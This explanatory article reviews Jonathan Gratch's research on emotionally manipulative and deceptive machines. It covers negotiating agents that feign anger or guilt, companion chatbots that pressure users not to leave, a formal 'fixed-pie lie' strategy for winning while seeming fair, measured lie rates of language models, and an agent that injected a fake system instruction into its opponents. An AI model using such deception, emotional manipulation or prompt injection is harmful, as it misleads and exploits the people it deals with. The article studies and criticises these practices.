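# Jonathan Gratch on emotional manipulation and deception by machines

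## Gratch's research and how machines influence people through emotion

Jonathan Gratch is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who builds machines that recognise, model and express emotion, and studies how people behave towards them. These machines include virtual characters that interview patients and negotiating agents, which are programs that bargain with a person. Gratch received a doctorate in computer science from the University of Illinois in 1995 and founded the journal *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* in 2010. The notice for an Oxford lecture, *The Promise and Peril of Emotionally Intelligent Machines* (2018), describes Gratch as a research professor of computer science and psychology and director for virtual human research at USC's Institute for Creative Technologies, with over 300 technical articles.

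Gratch also warns that such machines can manipulate and deceive the people who deal with them. Much of the evidence comes from agents that Gratch and colleagues built, so readers can check the ethical claims against measured effects.

The wider field is affective computing, a term that Rosalind Picard coined in 1997. Gratch (2021), in *The field of Affective Computing*, defines it as the study of recognising, understanding, simulating and stimulating affective states in the design of computer systems. "Affect" covers brief emotions such as anger, longer moods, attitudes towards things, and dispositions that can last for years. Gratch's survey gives as much room to models that predict what people will feel, and to the use of those models to shape what people decide, as it does to face-reading software, which is what outsiders mostly know the field for.

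### From event to emotion and back again

Most of those models rest on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise when someone judges how an event bears on their goals. The person judges whether the event helps or hinders a goal, whether they expected it, how much control they have over it, and who deserves the credit or blame. People feel fear when bad circumstances seem uncontrollable, but react more with anger when they feel some control. Because the theory ties emotions to goals and events, programmers can implement it in software. Gratch and Stacy Marsella did so in a model named EMA, which represents a situation as a plan and works out, for example, whether someone else's action threatens a goal in that plan.

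In reverse appraisal, an observer sees an event and the emotion someone shows after it, and infers what that person must want. Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale, Stephen Read and Gratch set out the idea in 2014, and Gratch's survey illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. Exploiting earns a player more points whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both exploit than if both cooperate. Suppose your opponent exploits you. You lose the same number of points whether they then look guilty or smile, but the expression affects how you should respond. Guilt suggests an accident, so it makes sense to offer another chance before punishing. If the opponent smiles, you should expect the same treatment next round, and retaliating starts to look sensible.

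A machine can put this inference to use in four steps:

1. It takes in a situation or a signal. In a game that means the moves and the payoffs; in a conversation it means words, voice or face.
2. It runs a model of appraisal to estimate how the person will judge what has just happened.
3. It displays the emotion that, according to the model, will lead the person to the desired conclusion.
4. The person reads an intention into the display and acts on it.

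The machine doesn't need to have the emotion or the intention for this sequence to work. A program that has just exploited its opponent could show guilt, get the opponent to cooperate for another round, and then exploit them again. In the survey, Gratch describes reverse appraisal as a useful framework for generating "persuasive emotional signals", and mentions in passing that it has helped an agent exploit people who thought afterward that the deal was fair.

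Machines are worse at recognising emotion than the industry's marketing suggests. Amazon advertised its Rekognition software as able to detect emotions such as happy or sad. Gratch found that, deep in the documentation, the company says the software detects emotions that "appear to be expressed on the face", meaning that it predicts what an onlooker would say about a picture. People smile out of politeness, surprise and even frustration. Kappas and Gratch (2023), in *These Aren't The Droids You Are Looking for*, conclude that nobody can reliably tell what a person feels at a given moment from expressive behaviour alone.

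That limits the danger less than one might hope. A negotiating agent doesn't need to see a person's face, because it can predict their reaction from the offers on the table. Emotion in written language has also become much easier for machines to detect. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025), which Gratch co-wrote, analysed 2,025 role-played disputes over a basketball jersey. It scored the emotion in each message with an older text classifier and with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. GPT-4o's anger scores correlated at 0.54 with the frustration that participants reported, against 0.29 for the older tool. In some cases the recognised emotions explained over 40% of the variation in how people felt about the outcome, compared with about 5% in earlier work on negotiations. Part of that increase must come from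 the subject matter, since disputes are more emotional than deals.

### The angry agent

In 2004, Gerben van Kleef and colleagues showed that negotiators concede more to an angry opponent and less to a happy one, but their participants believed the opponent was human. In 2011, *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, tested whether emotional displays still work when people know that a machine produced them. It repeated the earlier design but told all participants that their opponent was a computer.

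The researchers recruited 150 people from a business school's student pool. Each played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and bargained over the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. A perfect deal earned 760 points, including 400 for price. More points meant a better chance in a $100 lottery, and failing to agree meant no points. The agent made the same six offers to everybody, worth 110 points to the participant in the first round and 285 in the last, and only its display differed. After the participant's offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, the agent showed anger, happiness or no emotion, through either an animated face or a typed line. One of the angry lines called the offer ridiculous, while the happy ones expressed satisfaction with how things were going.

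The researchers measured how far each person's demands fell between the first and sixth rounds. Demands fell by an average of 150.6 points against the angry agent, about a fifth of the maximum, compared with 99.7 against the neutral agent and 48.3 against the happy one. The results were about the same whether the agent expressed emotion through its face or through text.

The difference between anger and happiness is statistically significant (p < .01), but neither differs significantly from the neutral agent (p = .159 for anger, p = .157 for happiness), and the paper treats those differences as trends. Showing one emotion rather than the other therefore moved people by roughly 100 points, but the experiment does not show whether an angry machine outperforms a neutral one. Gratch's survey cites the paper for the claim that people concede more to an angry negotiator even when a machine generates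 the anger, which is slightly stronger than these results support.

Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. Participants rated the neutral agent's anger at about 3.8 on a seven-point scale, so a program that made stingy offers without comment already seemed somewhat annoyed. The researchers also followed van Kleef's practice of excluding anyone who settled before the sixth round, so the data omit people who gave in early to the angry agent. This rule removed 24 people. Each of the six groups started with at least 24 members, but only 18 remained in the angry-text group and 16 in the happy-face group.

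De Melo and colleagues explain the effect by what people infer about their opponent's limits. An angry opponent seems to have a high minimum and to be close to walking away, so conceding seems prudent, while a happy opponent seems easy to satisfy, so people can hold out for more. If this explanation is right, the effect should change when anger means something different, and it does. Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, found that people who attached moral significance to what was being negotiated conceded less when the other side showed anger and more when it showed sadness. Rakshit and colleagues cite research showing that anger provokes retaliation in disputes, where a relationship has already gone bad.

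Knowing that an opponent is a machine changes some of people's reactions but does little to protect them from its emotional influence. *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, starts from neuroeconomic evidence that people behave differently with computers and show less activity in brain regions associated with inferring mental states. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*, de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018) compared agents with avatars, characters that people believe a human controls. When the displayed emotion reflected an intention to compete, participants cooperated just as little with avatars as with agents.

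### Benign and self-serving manipulation

In the 2018 lecture, Gratch described an empathetic agent that interviews patients about their mental health and gets more honest reports of symptoms than other screening methods. He presented this as part of the technology's promise. He also described a type of agent that reasons about human emotion and shapes it "to maximize profits", a use he classed among "Machiavellian ends".

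Much of the public criticism of affective computing concerned accuracy. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions. Gratch objects in the 2021 survey that the institute relied on narrow evidence, namely that machines fail to read basic emotions from pictures of faces without context. But Gratch adds that accuracy is not the only ethical concern. Even when a system's goals seem benign, such as helping people take their medicine or disclose symptoms of mental illness, "the use of emotional manipulation may be problematic". The problems "only magnify" when agents manipulate for their own benefit and to the user's detriment. The survey's example of disclosure is Gratch's own work on virtual interviewers, which had been an example of the technology's promise in 2018.

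For the self-serving case, the survey cites a working paper by Gratch, later published in the *Negotiation Journal* in February 2021 as *The Promise and Peril of Automated Negotiators*. In the abstract, Gratch describes algorithms that "detect, mimic, and leverage human psychology", can spot novice negotiators' common mistakes, and use models of human thinking to influence the outcome of a negotiation. A tutor could use such software to correct a novice's mistakes, but an opponent could use it to exploit them.

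### Where persuasion ends

This argument is thin. In the survey, Gratch gives the ethics of manipulation a few lines, hedges the benign case with "may be", and doesn't explain why benign manipulation would be wrong. He needs to explain it, because ordinary tact fits the description too. A nurse who speaks warmly while reminding a patient about pills uses an emotional signal to steer a choice, and hardly anyone objects. If every such use counts as emotional manipulation, the label doesn't show that something is wrong. If only wrongful uses count, we need a test for wrongfulness. Gratch gives no such test in the survey or in his work with Kappas, where they note "considerable ethical issues" when firms use information about people's feelings to sell things but leave the discussion to others.

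Gratch does contrast an agent that serves the user with one that gains by making the user worse off. This contrast ranks cases by how bad they are, but it doesn't determine which cases are manipulation. A shopkeeper's smile, for example, is fine even though the shopkeeper hopes to gain from it.

Concealment is another candidate. On one account, people catch feelings from each other, often without noticing, and a machine that exploited this would bypass its target's judgement. But hidden influence may not work well. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found subliminal advertising had a tiny effect on consumer choice (r = .059), and asks why a negotiating agent would use subliminal methods when a seller can openly frame an offer as scarce or prestigious. The 2011 experiment supports this point, since participants could see the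 anger and knew its source, yet their demands still depended on what the agent showed.

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper that tests the question on negotiations, argues that the ethics of a machine's lie depends partly on what people in a given culture expect. Applying this to emotion could change Gratch's ranking. If negotiators expect bluster from each other, a machine that shows anger for selfish ends may wrong nobody, while a medication reminder that shows concern in order to help could abuse the trust of a patient who had no reason to distrust it.

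Reverse appraisal suggests a more useful test, although Gratch does not propose it in the survey. An emotional display works because people treat it as evidence of what the other side wants or will do next, so one can ask whether that evidence is accurate. An agent's guilt is an accurate forecast if the agent will cooperate in the next round, whether or not it feels anything, and a deception if it will exploit the person again. By this standard the angry agent of 2011 deceived people. Its anger reflected no limit, because the program would have made the same next offer whatever the participant did. The test also provides some grounds for Gratch's unease about benign uses. A patient who takes a pill because a character seems worried may be acting on a worry that nobody has, even if taking the pill is the right choice.

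Some emotional pressure works without implying anything false, though, so a test of truthfulness would miss it. Much of the evidence from commercial products concerns this kind of pressure.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, all of which reward longer use. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

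Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. In *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, the university's own newspaper, that this was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot said it was hurt at being abandoned, hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.

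| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a single case, and the rates for the other five differ more than fourfold even though all of those firms gain from longer sessions, so the table is not a good measure of the profit motive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the behaviour in or it emerged from training the models.

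To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot they had built, then told them to say goodbye. On average, people who received a polite farewell sent 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from this comparison, and it is so high largely because the baseline was near zero. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all produced more engagement than the polite farewell. Because participants were told to say goodbye, the experiment did not test whether the tactics work on people who really want to leave.

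Curiosity kept people writing after the "one more thing" line, and anger led them to reply to pushier lines. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for the extra messages in the statistical analysis. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had just pretended to grab them by the arm. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook was as strong after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not need a long attachment.

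These results only partly match Gratch's mechanism. "I exist solely for you" displays distress from which the user can infer a need, much as in reverse appraisal, but it was among the weakest tactics. The strongest tactic made users aware that there was something they didn't know, and a human friend might say the same words when saying goodbye without anybody calling it manipulation.

Users may not punish the firms by leaving, either. In a last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, on a scale to 100. The restraint line scored 73.8 and the needy line 70.0, against 45.6 for a neutral goodbye. The curiosity hook scored 43.0, no worse than neutral. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral line in the study's own check, although De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it escapes notice. People seem to have noticed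 the manipulation but not minded it enough to leave.

On this evidence, the self-serving case was in commercial use by 2025, at least in the sense that chatbots were using emotional appeals that favoured the company over a user who had said goodbye. The harm to that user is harder to state, because the experiments measured a minute or so of extra chat and nobody has yet followed people who hear such lines every night from a companion they are attached to.

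## How a negotiating agent can lie and still seem fair

A negotiating agent can also deceive people about what it wants, without displaying emotion. The obvious lie is a bluff about power, such as inventing a better offer from another dealer. Bluffs can work, but they often leave the other side feeling abused and less willing to deal again. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson looked instead for a lie that wins the liar the better share of a deal while the victim believes it was fair.

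The setting is multi-issue bargaining, a negotiation over several items that each side may value differently. Suppose a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. She wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, the fair deal gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets $20 of value. If she falsely claims to like all fruit equally, she can take the three apples, worth $30 to her, and leave him the three oranges, worth $15 to him, in what looks like an even split.

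He is likely to believe her lie because it confirms what he already expected. People commonly have a fixed-pie bias, which means they assume that the other side wants exactly what they want, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

Human negotiators used this kind of trick long before machines did. Gratch and colleagues credit a 1997 paper by O'Connor and Carnevale, which describes feigning interest in something you don't want so that you can trade it for something you do. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* quotes a 2017 report by Facebook researchers whose dialogue agents learned to do this without being designed to deceive. The agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up.

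### The liar's problem

Gratch and colleagues split the problem into two tasks. The liar must learn the other side's priorities without revealing their own, then choose false priorities to report. The best false priorities earn the liar as much as possible from a deal that still looks fair and efficient to the victim. A deal is fair if the two payoffs are as close to equal as possible, and efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other.

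Let there be N issues, with an amount Lᵢ of each issue i to share out. The liar's true priorities are aᵢ, the victim's are bᵢ, and the false ones that the liar reports are fᵢ. Each set is a ranking that uses the numbers 1 to N once, with N for the most wanted issue. The liar receives xᵢ of each issue and the victim receives yᵢ. The problem then has two layers:

- Choose f to maximise Σ aᵢxᵢ, the liar's real payoff.
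- The deal itself must maximise Σ fᵢxᵢ, the liar's apparent payoff, subject to Σ fᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ (the liar must not seem to get more than the victim) and xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ Lᵢ (the two sides can't share out more than there is).

Nguyen and Gratch prove in a technical report that the fixed-pie lie is the best choice if the liar knows the victim's priorities and all issues have equal levels. In this lie, the liar claims to want exactly what the victim wants (f = b).

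For divisible goods, no lie can leave the victim worse off than the fixed-pie lie does if the deal must look fair and efficient. Halving every item would give each side half of the apparent total, and a deal that looks fair and efficient can't be worse than that. The victim must therefore get at least half of what all the items are worth to them, and the fixed-pie lie leaves them exactly half. It also makes every complete division look efficient, because both sides seem to want the same things, so the liar can pick whichever equal-looking division is actually worth the most to the liar.

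The argument fails when there is more of one item than another. A liar who pretends to care least about the most plentiful item makes the whole pile look less valuable to them, and can ask for more of it to make the split look even. Outside the proved case, the fixed-pie lie is a rule of thumb that often works. The model also leaves out many familiar lies, such as pleading desperate need, exaggerating one's alternatives or claiming a bonus for getting all three apples, because people in it can lie only about the order of their priorities.

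### Three pieces of fruit

A smaller example from the paper has one pear, one banana and one apple. The liar and the victim rank them in opposite orders.

| Fruit | True value to the liar | Value the liar claims | Value to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The liar gives up the apple, which looks like a sacrifice, and keeps the pear and the banana. Each side gets 3 by the claimed values, but the liar really gets 5.

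The paper doesn't give the outcome of an honest negotiation in this case, but it is easy to work out. If both sides told the truth and cut the banana in half, the liar would get the pear and half the banana, and the victim would get the apple and the other half, for 4 points each. The lie therefore moves one point from the victim to the liar. If the banana can't be cut, even an honest deal gives one side 5 points and the other 3, and the lie determines who gets the 5.

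The gap can be wider with more issues. With five divisible issues and opposite rankings, the same arithmetic gives two honest bargainers 10.5 each. If one of them lies, the liar gets 12.75 and the victim gets 7.5, so the liar gains less than the victim loses.

Gratch and colleagues checked all 14,400 pairs of rankings over five issues. When the issues were divisible, lying benefited the liar in every case except where the two sides actually had the same priorities. When they were indivisible, lying sometimes gained nothing but never left the liar worse off.

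### When the liar has to ask

Those results assume that the liar already knows what the victim wants. Usually the liar has to find out, and people expect something in return for what they reveal. An agent that asks "Do you like apples better than oranges?" will have to say something about its own tastes. If it pretends early on to love apples and then learns that the other side likes them least, it must either take apples it doesn't want or admit the lie.

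The paper models this as a series of questions followed by one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent picks the questions that most reduce its worst possible loss from guessing wrong. In the fruit example, if the agent knows only that the victim prefers apples to bananas, three rankings are possible. Offering only the apple works for two of them, but if the victim likes pears best, the offer looks unfair and the victim turns it down.

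The researchers simulated three ways for an agent to answer when its opponent asked questions in return. One agent told the fixed-pie lie from the start, claiming to prefer A to B if the opponent did. Another revealed as little as possible, answering a question about A and B with a remark about C and D. The third was honest and as helpful as it could be. Each agent negotiated over five issues with a truthful opponent whose priorities were the opposite of its own, and asked between one and ten rounds of questions before making its offer.

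Both deceptive agents earned more than the honest one after only a few questions, and the fixed-pie liar did best once the opponent's priorities were fully known. But at some points in between, the honest agent earned the most. The evasive agent fell behind because it committed itself to statements before it knew which lies would be useful. Its one advantage over the fixed-pie liar was that it could still become honest later.

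### Would people fall for it?

Gratch and colleagues then recruited 75 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants imagined that they were dividing a basket of fruit and read a dialogue with a hypothetical opponent. The opponent either told the fixed-pie lie, honestly stated its priorities, or asked questions and revealed nothing. The final offer was the same for everyone.

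| What the opponent said | Accepted the offer | Fairness of offer (1–5) | Trust in opponent (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest statements | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| No information | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

Acceptance and perceived fairness were significantly higher after the lie than after honesty or silence. Satisfaction was also higher, but not significantly, and trust didn't differ. The groups were small. The published test statistics fit 23 of 26 people accepting after the lie, 15 of 26 after honesty and 15 of 27 after silence, which adds up to 79 people rather than 75.

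Participants in the honest condition could see that the opponent was keeping the larger share, and many turned the offer down for that reason. Those who heard the lie got the same offer but couldn't see the inequality. The paper takes the result to mean that people even prefer these deceptive strategies to honesty, but participants preferred a deal that looked equal, and nothing suggests that they liked being lied to. The study also had no condition in which an honest opponent made a fair offer, so we can't tell from it whether a liar does better than someone who is both truthful and fair.

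The dialogues were also hypothetical, and nobody could argue back or make a counteroffer, which is one way to expose the lie. *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, a 2017 paper by Mell and Gratch, had 196 people negotiate live for up to ten minutes with agents that never lied. Some agents answered direct questions about their priorities, while others revealed a priority only after the person had revealed one. Pairs with a secretive agent ran out of time more often, and both the person and the agent ended with fewer points. So with real people, the 2016 paper's advice to ask a lot, stay vague and invent the lies later risks ending in no agreement at all, which its simulation leaves out.

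### What pays among language models

Negotiating agents now mostly run on large language models, which can tell the lie in fluent prose. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two countries bargain over a river. The model playing one country was instructed to deceive. Its top priority was irrigation, but it said hydropower mattered more, which was the other side's top priority. When its counterpart expressed surprise, it replied that its farmers had switched to drought-resistant crops.

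The largest test of which bargaining styles succeed is a competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025. In it, 278 people wrote instructions for agents, which then bargained with each other 180,098 times over things like a chair, a rental contract and a job (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The researchers used a language model to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

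Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant ones earned more. An agent named "The Art of the Deal", told to use ruthless tactics, struggled because others kept walking away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

The competition scored warmth but not honesty, so its results don't show that honesty helps an agent negotiate. One successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else, and then to use everything it learned from listening "to get every drop of value" out of the deal. This resembles the strategy in the subtitle of the 2016 paper, *How to win at negotiation while seeming like a nice guy*.

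Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. The trick would hardly fool a person, but it let the agent learn the other side's position without revealing its own, which is in effect the first half of the misrepresentation game. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of agents. A fixed-pie liar might avoid such low ratings, since its victims don't notice anything wrong.

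The contest is a limited guide. Every negotiation was a single encounter between machines, so no reputation carried over. The organisers scored agents partly on the impression they left on their counterparts, which directly rewarded being liked. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and needs a deal.

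The evidence that falsehoods themselves help a negotiator is weaker. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 11,200 negotiations between agents running on eight models. False or unsupported claims, such as threats to turn to other buyers who didn't exist, had almost no correlation with an agent's payoff. Presenting a flexible preference as fixed was only slightly correlated with it (r = 0.08). But many of these falsehoods look like blunders, such as misstating the last offer, so they are a poor test of calculated lies like the fixed-pie lie, which requires an agent to model what the other side wants and build a deal around it.

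Recent language models do lie in negotiations, whether or not lying helps them. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate in exercises from business-school courses and had the transcripts judged for deception. Lie rates were about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Models from xAI lied much less, at rates in the single digits or low teens. None of these studies tests the fixed-pie lie on people with something to lose, so the 2016 experiment remains the most direct evidence here that it works on humans.

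### Whether such lies are wrong

*The Misrepresentation Game* considers whether anyone should build such agents by briefly surveying other people's views on misrepresentation in negotiation. Some writers consider it legal and even ethical. The American Bar Association's code forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but it doesn't count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts, on the grounds that people should expect some "puffing". Others object that such lies are unethical even where they are legal, because they harm the other side. A third view is that it may be wrong to mislead in words but acceptable to convey the same false information through emotional expressions.

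Gratch and colleagues report these positions without choosing one. They say they aim to help people recognise and resist deception, partly by giving students deceptive opponents to practise on, and they call the fixed-pie lie "especially nasty to the opponent". Yet in their last paragraph they write that the findings suggest negotiators "should adopt" this lie. In context this is advice about winning, but it is odd in a paper that leaves an ethical question open.

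Some researchers have since made deception an explicit goal. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), part of a long-running tournament for negotiating software, rewarded agents for the deals they made and for how well they misled their opponents. The opponents were other programs, which makes the exercise easier to defend than deceiving people.

The tolerance of puffing probably covers the fixed-pie lie, which is a statement about how much one values things. But puffing is tolerated because it is harmless to the extent that listeners expect and discount it, and the fixed-pie lie works only on someone who believes it. The objection from harm fits better. In the 2016 experiment, acceptance was 30 percentage points lower when people knew the opponent's real priorities, so many who accepted the liar's deal would probably have rejected it had they known the truth. This weakens the reply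 that the victim agreed to the deal and is better off than with none.

The view that favours emotional displays is hard to reconcile with reverse appraisal, since people infer goals from emotions much as they do from words. An agent that looks pained at giving up the apple leads the victim to believe that it wanted the apple. The victim ends up with the same false belief and the same loss as if the agent had lied in words. The displays in the 2011 experiment swayed even people who knew they faced a program, which weakens the possible defence that everybody expects some acting in a negotiation.

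*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a 2021 paper by other authors, offers a way to sort these cases. It defines a lie as asserting something you don't believe, and holds that a lie is wrong when it breaches an "invitation of trust". The invitation exists if the listener can reasonably believe, given the conventions of the setting, that the speaker is assuring them that the statement is true. A car dealer who gives a false lowest price doesn't breach this trust, because North American buyers know not to take such claims literally. But it is wrong for the dealer to lie about whether mechanics have certified the airbags, because buyers are entitled to rely on statements about safety.

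The proposal even gives a reason not to build a machine that never lies. In one example, a dealer truthfully says that $32,000 is the lowest possible price. The buyer assumes this is an opening bid and offers less. The dealer can't go lower, so the buyer leaves annoyed, and both lose a deal that a conventional fib might have saved.

The fixed-pie lie falls between lying about the price and lying about the airbags, since it concerns neither a bottom line nor a checkable fact about the goods. How the agent tells it matters a good deal. In the 2016 model, the victim honestly reveals a preference and the agent responds with a false one, apparently returning the favour. This exchange looks like a clear invitation to trust. Gratch and colleagues assume that most people bargain in this honest, reciprocal way. If they are right, the lie is usually wrong by the 2021 standard, though it might be fair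 play between two professionals who expect each other to disguise their priorities.

Machines complicate the standard, because people may trust a bot on subjects where they would doubt a salesperson. A chatbot could then do wrong by lying about its lowest price when a human dealer would not. The 2021 paper treats this as a matter for surveys. It also models a company's incentive to have its bot lie, which grows with the weight customers give to the bot's words. Surveys won't fix one weakness in the paper's definition. If enough agents lie about their priorities, it stops being reasonable to believe them, so the lies no longer invite trust and the definition permits them, even though newcomers who haven't learned to expect the lies would still lose out.

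## Why people may behave less ethically through an AI agent

Most negotiating agents work for a principal, the person whose money or job is at stake, and that person may be able to decide how honest the agent should be. In *The power to harm*, Gratch and Fast (2022) argue that people may behave less ethically through an agent than they would in person. Their argument also covers AI assistants that interview applicants, evaluate workers and set pay. Users increasingly tell these assistants how to do the job as well as what to do, so in effect they choose the assistant's ethics.

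Gratch and Fast start from research on organisations, where people have long acted through human agents. According to them, acting indirectly makes people misjudge how ethically they will behave. People who act through an agent believe they are acting ethically, yet they show less benevolence to the people affected, receive less blame for lapses and expect less retaliation. Gratch and Fast warn that acting through an AI agent could bypass the usual social and regulatory checks in the same way.

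Max Bazerman and colleagues found that consumers react with less anger to a steep rise in drug prices when a pharmaceutical company acts through an intermediary than when it raises the price itself. It is less clear whether people also escape blame when they act through AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered a case in which a person gave an AI an innocuous goal and the AI pursued it by illegal means, and they blamed the AI more than the person. But that person hadn't asked for anything wrong, and someone who tells an agent to lie has a much weaker excuse.

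In a short statement, *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, Gratch (2023) attributes the problem to weaker social ties. Teammates who deal with each other directly form bonds, care about each other's goals and call out bad behaviour. Face-to-face negotiators feel guilty when they take advantage of someone. Gratch says these checks weaken when people interact through virtual assistants. He also reports finding that people are more likely to tell an AI assistant to use deception and emotional manipulation to get unfair deals. The closest evidence for this last claim comes from a questionnaire.

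### What people would let an agent do

The questionnaire is the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory (ANTI). In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Mell, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues adapted it from an older scale of inappropriate negotiation strategies. It lists 17 tactics, grouped into five scales, and people rate each tactic from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The answers can also be used as settings for an agent.

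| Scale | Items | Example | Mean rating, Study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | 3 | Open with a demand far above what you hope to get | 5.18 |
| Withholding ("lies of omission") | 3 | Hide your real bottom line | 5.09 |
| Positive emotion (rapport-building) | 4 | Seem to care about the opponent's welfare | 4.87 |
| Misrepresentation ("lies of commission") | 3 | Misstate your goals and interests | 3.69 |
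| Negative emotion ("lies of emotion") | 4 | Express anger to extract concessions | 3.40 |

The fixed-pie lie would count as misrepresentation. Mell and colleagues combine misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion into a single deception score. People who endorse one tactic tend to endorse the others, so the score is statistically reliable (α = .88), but it mixes tactics of very different moral weight. Most people would call hiding a bottom line ordinary prudence, and participants found withholding about as acceptable as tough bargaining.

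Feigned warmth doesn't count towards the deception score. Mell and colleagues reason that positive emotion mainly builds rapport, while negative emotion misleads by making an offer seem worse than it is or suggesting that the agent is losing interest. The items don't divide so neatly. Giving the impression of being very disappointed counts as a lie of emotion, while giving the impression of caring about the opponent's personal welfare counts as building rapport, even though software may feel neither disappointment nor concern.

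The disappointment may be a more accurate signal than the positive emotions, since an offer can really fall short of what the principal wants. An agent ordered to maximise its principal's gains at the opponent's expense doesn't look after the opponent. Some of the positive items, such as conveying a positive disposition, are harmless, but the items about liking and caring invite a trust that the principal may intend to exploit.

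Counting the four positive items as deception would also raise average endorsement in Study 1 from about 3.99 to 4.24, because people are fairly comfortable with feigned warmth.

### Three studies of what people authorise

In Study 1, 741 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined a negotiation over something important to them, such as a car or a house. Some imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them, and others imagined negotiating for themselves. Those with an agent endorsed deception more (4.17 vs. 3.86, p = .001). The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and came mainly from less experienced negotiators, who were more willing to deceive through an agent than in person. Experienced negotiators were about equally willing either way.

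Mell and colleagues report this difference only for the combined score, so we can't tell whether people wanted their agents to lie more or just to give less away.

Study 2 repeated the comparison with 173 people. Endorsement was again higher for an agent, but the difference was not significant (4.00 vs. 3.74, p = .18). With a sample of that size, a real effect as small as Study 1's would fail to reach significance more than half the time, so the result is weak evidence for or against an effect.

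Study 2 mainly tested whether bad experiences of negotiating make people more willing to deceive. Unpleasant memories predicted more deception, but only when the researchers held the amount of experience constant. Without that control, the correlation was close to zero (r = −.05). People with more experience endorsed deception more, but they also remembered their negotiations as more pleasant.

In Study 3, 190 participants each filled in the ANTI to program an agent that would negotiate with other people. They then spent ten minutes negotiating how to divide 20 items with an agent that supposedly represented another participant, and filled in the ANTI again. Some faced a tough agent, which first demanded nearly everything and then conceded in small steps, and others faced a fair one. Half of the agents were also rude. For example, when a participant complained "Your offer sucks!", a rude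 agent might reply "Well, so does your face!" None of the agents lied or withheld information.

Rudeness made no reliable difference to what people would authorise afterwards, but toughness did. Mell, Lucas and Gratch had already published a breakdown of the same experiment in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018).

| Endorsement of | Tough opponent, before → after | Fair opponent, before → after |
|---|---|---|
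| Misrepresentation | 3.63 → 4.09 | 3.96 → 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 → 3.99 | 3.93 → 3.50 |
| Combined deception score | 4.10 → 4.32 | 4.30 → 3.99 |

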